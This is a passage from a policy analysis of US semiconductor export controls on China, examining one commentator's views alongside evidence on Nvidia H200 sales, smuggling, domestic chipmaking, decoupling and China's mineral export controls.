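Beijing is also trying to keep the upper layers of the stack Chinese. In April 2026 it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved its headquarters and core team from China to Singapore. Zhang took this as a warning that promising firms can't join the US stack simply by moving abroad.

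### The US guidance on Ascend

In a May 2025 commentary, Zhang describes "a sweeping US ban" on Ascend chips, "extended globally". Her description follows the first version of a May 13 press release, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security said that using the chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. The bureau soon replaced that sentence with a milder one about the risks of using them.

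The guidance created no new prohibition but applied an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in goods they know were made or supplied in breach of US export rules. The bureau considered such a breach likely for the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and warned that anyone who used them without authorisation risked penalties. "Ban" therefore overstates the legal position, though a bank or cloud company that depends on American technology might still avoid the chips. Zhang correctly adds that users could lose access to US technology even where their own country's law allows Ascends.

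### Nvidia's sales to China

While discouraging the use of Huawei's chips, Washington repeatedly changed its policy on Nvidia's. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia made for China as a less powerful version of the H200, by requiring a licence. It reversed this decision in July. That summer Chinese officials began discouraging companies from buying the H20, which McGuire thought was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain something better. On December 8 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

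If Beijing was bargaining for the H200, it made surprisingly little use of the access it won. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But in July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland.

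By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to two unnamed sources in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. That number may be too high. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would cost $12 billion, but Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation to China in the three months to October 25. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales elsewhere.

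Chinese companies wanted the chips. AsiaOne reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow. Beijing reportedly wanted companies to keep their H200s for training and use Chinese chips for inference where possible. This rationing makes sense if the aim is to build demand for Ascends without stopping work on new models.

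On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped sending licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before and returned on November 23. By then the US rule on remote access was also in force. Hutong estimates that overseas data centres provide about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, and Tencent warned that the rule could delay a future model. An equity analyst told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax were the most exposed, because they would have to rent computing from larger rivals.

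Other Nvidia chips reach China illegally, and estimates of how many vary widely. The Straits Times described the smuggling of Nvidia's most advanced chips as modest. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the total for restricted chips at more than 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly 750,000 chips if each used as much power as those in an NVL72 rack. Their public evidence is a gap in trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan by value than Taiwan records as exports to China, because China counts goods by where they were made, even if they arrive through Malaysia or Indonesia. Servers from those two countries averaged $350,000 to $450,000 in value, far more than ordinary machines.

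Some of those servers could be legal, since a licensed H200 server might cost about the same. But Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026, several times the licensed sales that Nvidia reported for its latest quarter. The trade data don't prove the 1.5-gigawatt estimate, which rests partly on private sources, but they make it hard to believe that the trade is modest.

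In May 2026, shortly before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Zhang suggested that Trump "may view advanced NVIDIA chips as a negotiating card", especially as Chinese alternatives improved. Two earlier events support this reading. The H200 approval came after a summit and trade talks. And according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested in November that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The chips are a weaker bargaining tool, however, if Beijing limits how many its companies may accept.

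### Decoupling and the "Silicon Curtain"

Decoupling is the separation of two countries' supply chains, technical standards, innovation systems and markets. Zhang (2024), who began a career in technology at IBM in Greater China, illustrated it with IBM's retreat from China. IBM once helped Huawei reorganise its product development, but by September 2024 IBM had closed its main research and development laboratories in China. Zhang warned that a "Silicon Curtain" could divide the world, as the Iron Curtain once did, into one technological sphere led by the United States and its allies and another led by China.

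Zhang holds Washington only partly responsible for the split. Google withdrew its search service from mainland China in 2010. In 2014, eight years before the first big US package of chip controls, Beijing began a campaign to reduce reliance on IBM, Oracle and the data-storage company EMC.

Full separation would end the two countries' exchange of data, staff, capital and knowledge and their dependence on each other's suppliers, while partial separation would end only some of these ties. Zhang's May 2025 commentary came close to predicting full separation, describing a "hardened bipolar contest" in which non-alignment was "becoming untenable". But it also described Indonesia as a swing state that both sides courted and neither constrained, and noted that US-Chinese research partnerships were still the most numerous in the world.

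A year later Zhang thought full decoupling unlikely, because China still needed foreign lithography machines and the United States couldn't entirely do without Chinese suppliers and markets. This position is better supported, since Chinese developers that train on Nvidia chips and run the finished models on Ascends are using both stacks. But the shipping halt and the remote-access rule of November 2026 push computing closer to separation than it was when Zhang wrote.

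Zhang expects the split to impose costs on other countries. Companies may have to meet two sets of technical standards and governance rules and support two kinds of software, and Australia could end up working within both systems. Zhang doesn't estimate the cost, which is largely hypothetical for now. The losses in South-East Asia are more immediate. Kok and colleagues reported that bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. These losses come from a US rule about who may use the chips, however, not from incompatible standards. Sun and Zhang recommended that Australia invest in its own AI research infrastructure and choose scientific partnerships more for their quality than for politics.

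### Zhang's advice and the security case against it

In 2024 Zhang advised Washington to intervene less in technology, reconsider protectionist trade policies and treat China as "a collaborator, not a competitor". She advised Beijing to lower its trade and regulatory barriers, govern more transparently and protect intellectual property better, while continuing to develop its own technology. She also wanted the two governments to agree on frameworks for data security and ethical standards in AI.

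McGuire argues for keeping the controls because computing power is the one advantage that Washington can protect. In McGuire's view, China equals or surpasses the United States in every other part of AI, including data, talent and electricity. Three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four large companies had shared them equally, each could have built a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Chinese firms could also have built subsidised data centres abroad to compete with American ones.

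McGuire's forecast assumed that Beijing would let the chips in, but Beijing mostly didn't. McGuire also says more about how the United States would lose its lead than about what China's armed forces would do with the computing power. Zhang's advice to Washington has a larger gap, because Zhang calls for a balance between national security and collaboration without saying which chips the United States could safely sell. Washington has justified the controls since 2022 partly by the military uses of advanced chips. Zhang's advice that Beijing protect intellectual property better is easier to defend, since it wouldn't require the United States to give anything up. Beijing has instead restricted chip imports and blocked the Manus sale.

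By May 2026 Zhang no longer thought the United States and China could stop competing. Zhang wrote that the question for Trump and Xi was whether they could keep the competition from becoming a lasting technological rupture.

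## Whether the controls slow or speed Chinese innovation

Zhang's case that US controls speed up Chinese chipmaking starts with a problem inside China. In June 2023, Zhang argued that the industry's largest barrier was poor coordination between buyers and suppliers, a bigger obstacle than shortages of money or talent. The argument has four steps:

- Chinese manufacturers preferred imported chips, tools and materials because they were better and sometimes cheaper, so domestic suppliers had few customers and little feedback.
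- The controls force those manufacturers to buy from domestic suppliers.
- A decade of investment has made the suppliers good enough to respond.
- The controls have therefore opened a "window of opportunity" for Chinese firms to catch up.

### Customers for Chinese suppliers

A chipmaking machine improves through use. When an etching tool starts to give uneven results after a few thousand wafers, the factory's engineers report the fault and the toolmaker corrects it in the next version. A toolmaker without orders learns of few such faults, so its machines stay worse than foreign ones and factories keep buying the foreign ones. A factory has little reason to buy the worse machines on its own, since it would pay for the spoiled wafers while its competitors would also benefit from the improved tool.

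CSIS supports Zhang on the history. The Chinese government pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results. State support from 2014 did little to change this, and domestic toolmakers' share of their home market grew quickly only after the controls began. CSIS says the controls gave buyers their own reason to switch, because they feared losing foreign supplies. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the controls also brought into line Chinese organisations that had been less committed to replacing US technology.

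Some of the pressure to buy Chinese chips has come from Beijing itself. In 2024 it reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. In January 2025, Zhang (2025) noted that Beijing had encouraged industry associations to steer companies away from US chips. That August, Zhang wrote in The Diplomat (2025) that purchase agreements obliged state bodies and large technology companies to buy Chinese chips even when they cost more or performed worse. Beijing could have taken these steps without any US controls, which makes it harder to say how much effect the controls had.

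FDD, a Washington think tank that favours targeted controls, goes further and says that Xi Jinping's self-reliance policy is not a response to US policy at all (FDD 2025). The policy is certainly older than the controls. China first included semiconductors in state planning in 1956, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023). The Institute of Geoeconomics' *China determined not to be slowed by U.S. chip controls* says that China was worried about Western export restrictions even before the Made in China 2025 programme began in 2015.

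But Zhang (2024) wrote that the controls had "accelerated" a split already under way, and doesn't claim that they created the policy. The long history supports Zhang's argument, because decades of official support had not won over the buyers, and that began to change after the controls started. The controls are the most likely cause, though a boom in factory building also gave Chinese toolmakers more orders to compete for, and CSIS's figures don't separate the two effects.

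The evidence on finished chips is less clear. The Korea Times (2026) reports that China made a record 484.3 billion chips in 2025, 85.2 percent more than in 2020, or about 13 percent more each year. That count gives a cheap power chip the same weight as an AI processor. The newspaper also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that domestic suppliers met about 14 percent of Chinese demand, compared with CSIS's figure of about 30 percent. The two estimates probably define domestic supply or demand differently, and neither shows what the share would have been without controls.

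Zhang may also overstate the size of the market that Beijing can direct towards domestic suppliers. In January 2025 Zhang wrote, without naming a source, that China accounts for roughly 65.6 percent of "global semiconductor market revenue". That figure is plausible as the share of the world's chips shipped to China. The country's $385 billion of chip imports in 2024 would be about 64 percent of a $600 billion industry, which is roughly the value Zhang (2023) gave. But Chinese factories put many of those chips into phones and computers for export, so 65.6 percent is almost certainly too high as a measure of what Chinese users consume. A foreign brand that objected to Chinese chips could also move its assembly elsewhere.

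### Whether the suppliers were ready

The June 2023 article is not quite consistent about the suppliers. Zhang says poor coordination had stunted them, but also that ten years of investment had brought "rapid generational upgrades within closed feedback loops". Both can be true if suppliers had improved their products with a few partners but had not sold them widely. That achievement is too narrow to support the argument, especially since Zhang put domestic substitution below 5 percent in most segments.

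A stronger incentive to innovate does not give China the chipmaking machines it lacks. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) points out that China has received no EUV machines since 2019. Huawei is nonetheless close to producing millions of AI chips, because most Chinese buyers can still legally import the older immersion DUV machines. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists other gaps in the controls, including materials, some tools, technology for older nodes and training for Chinese staff.

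Some of the progress that Zhang attributes to the controls therefore depended on gaps in them. If the allies had blocked immersion machines as completely as EUV machines, Chinese companies would have had a stronger incentive to build their own but would probably have made fewer advanced chips. Zhang accepts that China still needs foreign lithography. In July 2023, Zhang suggested that China might close its technology gap on its own in five to eight years, between 2028 and 2031, but did not explain the estimate. Three weeks earlier, Zhang had called any specific timeframe hard to predict.

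### The precedent of earlier relocations

Zhang finds a precedent in the three earlier relocations of chipmaking, which allowed latecomers to enter the industry with government help. But the leading companies moved lower-value work abroad then because it suited them, and the latecomers could buy the leaders' machines, license their technology and sell to their customers.

In 2000, Hu Qili, then China's information industry minister, drew the same lesson. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* quotes him as saying that South Korea's three big chip companies "built up their fortunes on their cooperation with the United States and Japan". He thought China could not succeed by developing chips in isolation. The relocations show that subsidised latecomers can catch up when they have foreign technology, which the controls restrict.

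Huawei is a closer precedent. When Washington cut Huawei off from US technology in 2019, the company seemed to face irreversible decline. By 2024, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, its Pura 70 phones contained 33 components from China and only 5 from elsewhere. The number of parts is a poor measure of their value or difficulty, but Huawei clearly found suppliers it had not needed before. It also had foreign help, since TSMC unknowingly made much of the silicon for its AI chips.

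Open trade can strengthen Chinese competitors too. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that Tesla helped build a Chinese supply chain for electric cars that now serves its rivals. A fair test of the controls would compare today's Chinese chip industry with one that had kept learning from foreign companies. Zhang never makes that comparison, but does warn that self-sufficiency can turn into self-isolation and advises China to keep an open mind about foreign partners.

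### From "uncertain" to "mixed"

In June 2023, Zhang called the long-term effectiveness of the controls "uncertain" and thought they were unlikely to stop Chinese progress altogether. By January 2025, Zhang thought Chinese producers might use the loss of foreign supplies to grow and improve. Later that month, Sun and Zhang wrote that DeepSeek's success raised questions about how well US restrictions were working. According to the commentary UTS published in May, the United States and its allies might benefit in the near future, but the long game looked "far murkier".

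In the August 2025 article in The Diplomat, Zhang gave more weight to the harm. Zhang wrote that DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia chips for training after failed runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that the controls had slowed some of China's advanced model training. Zhang still expected the controls to push Beijing towards self-reliance over time. In May 2026 Zhang called the results "mixed". Chinese firms faced higher costs and had less access to the best hardware, but the controls had also sped up the development of domestic alternatives.

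Zhang's wording has changed more than the position, since Zhang already argued in 2023 that the controls both slow and speed Chinese innovation. The main difference is that Zhang forecast faster domestic development then and later said it had happened, which the growth of Chinese toolmakers supports. However, a verdict of "mixed" is hard to prove wrong, because almost any outcome between collapse and complete catch-up would fit it, and Zhang doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

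Outside assessments have moved in a similar direction. *Balancing the Ledger*, which CSIS published after the October 2023 rules, also found a "mixed picture". The memory maker YMTC was reportedly laying off 10 percent of its staff, and SMIC had warned that trouble getting equipment might delay a new plant by one or two quarters. In 2025, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell wrote for CSIS that the controls had only "briefly set back" China. In 2026 the same three writers suggested that the controls might be achieving what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not, so the two articles count as one opinion. The three writers also link a 9.8 percent fall in Chinese chip output in 2022 to the controls, but the first big package came only in October of that year.

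### Weaponised interdependence and China's minerals

By May 2026 Zhang was explaining this pattern through weaponised interdependence, in which one country coerces another that depends on its goods or networks. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term in 2019, arguing that global networks often run through a few hubs and that a government with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or cut others off. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) applies the idea to China's dependence on imported chip technology, but asks whether US controls are as powerful as their advocates believe.

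Zhang also argues that each coercive act paradoxically weakens the power behind it, because it gives the target more reason to reduce its dependence. This happens only if the target can actually obtain a substitute, and how long that takes matters a great deal. A government might sensibly use its leverage now if the target would need 15 years to escape it.

China's own export controls test the same question with the roles reversed. On July 3, 2023, a week after Zhang named critical minerals as a possible way to retaliate against Japan, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. Manufacturers use the two metals in radar, fibre optics, infrared lenses and some chips. *China's Mineral Export Restrictions* (2025), from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, concludes that the mineral controls of 2023 and 2024 were mainly a response to US technology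 restrictions. China banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025.

Zhang thought China's position was very strong. She wrote in July 2023 that China made 90 percent of gallium products and 68 percent of germanium products but earned less than $100 million a year from exporting them, so it could stop selling at little cost. Building an independent supply chain could cost the United States and its allies more than $20 billion and take years or even decades.

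The United States coped better than this estimate implied. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, international retail prices of the high-purity metals rose more than 200 percent, but American gallium consumption held steady. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell from 424,000 kilograms in 2022 to 110,000 in 2025, while American companies bought more gallium metal and made more wafers at home. China's share of US gallium metal imports had dropped from over half in 2019 to less than a fifth, and much of that drop came before the controls. The evidence for germanium is thinner because the US Geological Survey doesn't publish annual consumption figures.

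This supports Zhang's paradox only in part, because the United States found other ways to obtain gallium but has not replaced Chinese production. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* estimates that China still makes 98 percent of the world's primary gallium, so suppliers in Japan, Germany and Canada may depend on Chinese raw metal. The Takshashila Institution describes two US government grants for domestic gallium, which total about $36 million, or 0.2 percent of Zhang's $20 billion.

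Rare earths gave China more immediate leverage. China placed controls on seven of them on April 4, 2025, after new US tariffs, according to ORF America's *China’s Critical Mineral Export Controls*. That July, China got the US to lift limits on chip design software, which shows that coercion can work before the target finds a substitute, even if it also encourages new suppliers. In *China has moved to curb supply of critical minerals*, Zhang (2025) saw an opening for Australia to become one of those suppliers.

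A government can also weaken the target's incentive by easing its controls at the right time. Zhang wrote in 2023 that China could wait until its rivals had invested heavily in new plants and then relax its restrictions, so that cheaper Chinese metal would draw buyers back. The Takshashila Institution's *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026) likewise argues that steady pressure unites China's rivals, while relief for only some of them encourages defection. Medeiros and Polk (2025) go further and suggest that Beijing uses its export controls partly to reinforce the world's dependence on Chinese technology.

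Nvidia's Jensen Huang uses similar reasoning when arguing that sales of US chips keep China dependent. The H200 didn't have that effect because Beijing held most of the chips back.

### Faster growth and a wider gap

Export controls can speed the growth of China's chipmakers while slowing its AI developers and leaving the country as a whole further behind. In an invented example, China without controls obtains 100 units of computing power a year, 10 from domestic chips and 90 from imports. With controls it obtains only 40, of which 30 are domestic. Domestic output triples, but the total falls by 60 percent.

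If the United States had 400 units in both cases, its lead would grow from 4 times China's total to 10 times. Chinese chipmakers would have to triple their output again, to 90 units, to bring China's total back to 100.

The example also shows that a rising domestic share can be misleading, since the share rises from 10 to 75 percent partly because imports have collapsed. The same caution applies to a TrendForce forecast, cited by CSIS, that Chinese suppliers will have 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026. The Chinese toolmakers' gains are more solid, since many US toolmakers were also selling more to China as the market grew.

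David Feith of the Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027. He attributes much of this gap to the controls. His estimate compares individual chips and doesn't account for how many each company makes.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares estimates of the total computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In its looser scenario, Chinese firms can rent American chips through US cloud companies. In the tighter one, Washington enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the US lead in 2030.

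| US policy | Chinese chip output grows weakly | Chinese chip output grows strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Tighter controls leave China further behind in both columns, but if Zhang is right, US policy also affects which column China ends up in. If tighter controls led to strong growth in Chinese output and looser ones to weak growth, the US lead in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. Tighter controls would still have given the US a much larger lead in 2027, at 12 times instead of 7.

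The value of a temporary lead depends on how AI develops in those years. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power. If they are right, delaying China by a few years could matter more than a stronger Chinese chip industry afterwards. Huang and others expect AI to develop in a more ordinary way, in which case the delay would matter less and Chinese self-reliance would be a more serious drawback.

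Zhang thinks chips alone won't decide the AI race. In The Diplomat, Zhang argued that China's many early users, engineers and data centres could help it spread AI through the economy even if its best models lagged. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also stresses adoption, and adds that better algorithms let developers such as DeepSeek do more with less computing power. But American companies can also use more efficient methods, and run them on more chips.

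Zhang warned in the same article that a long shortage might also push some of the leading researchers who develop those methods to Singapore, Toronto or Abu Dhabi.
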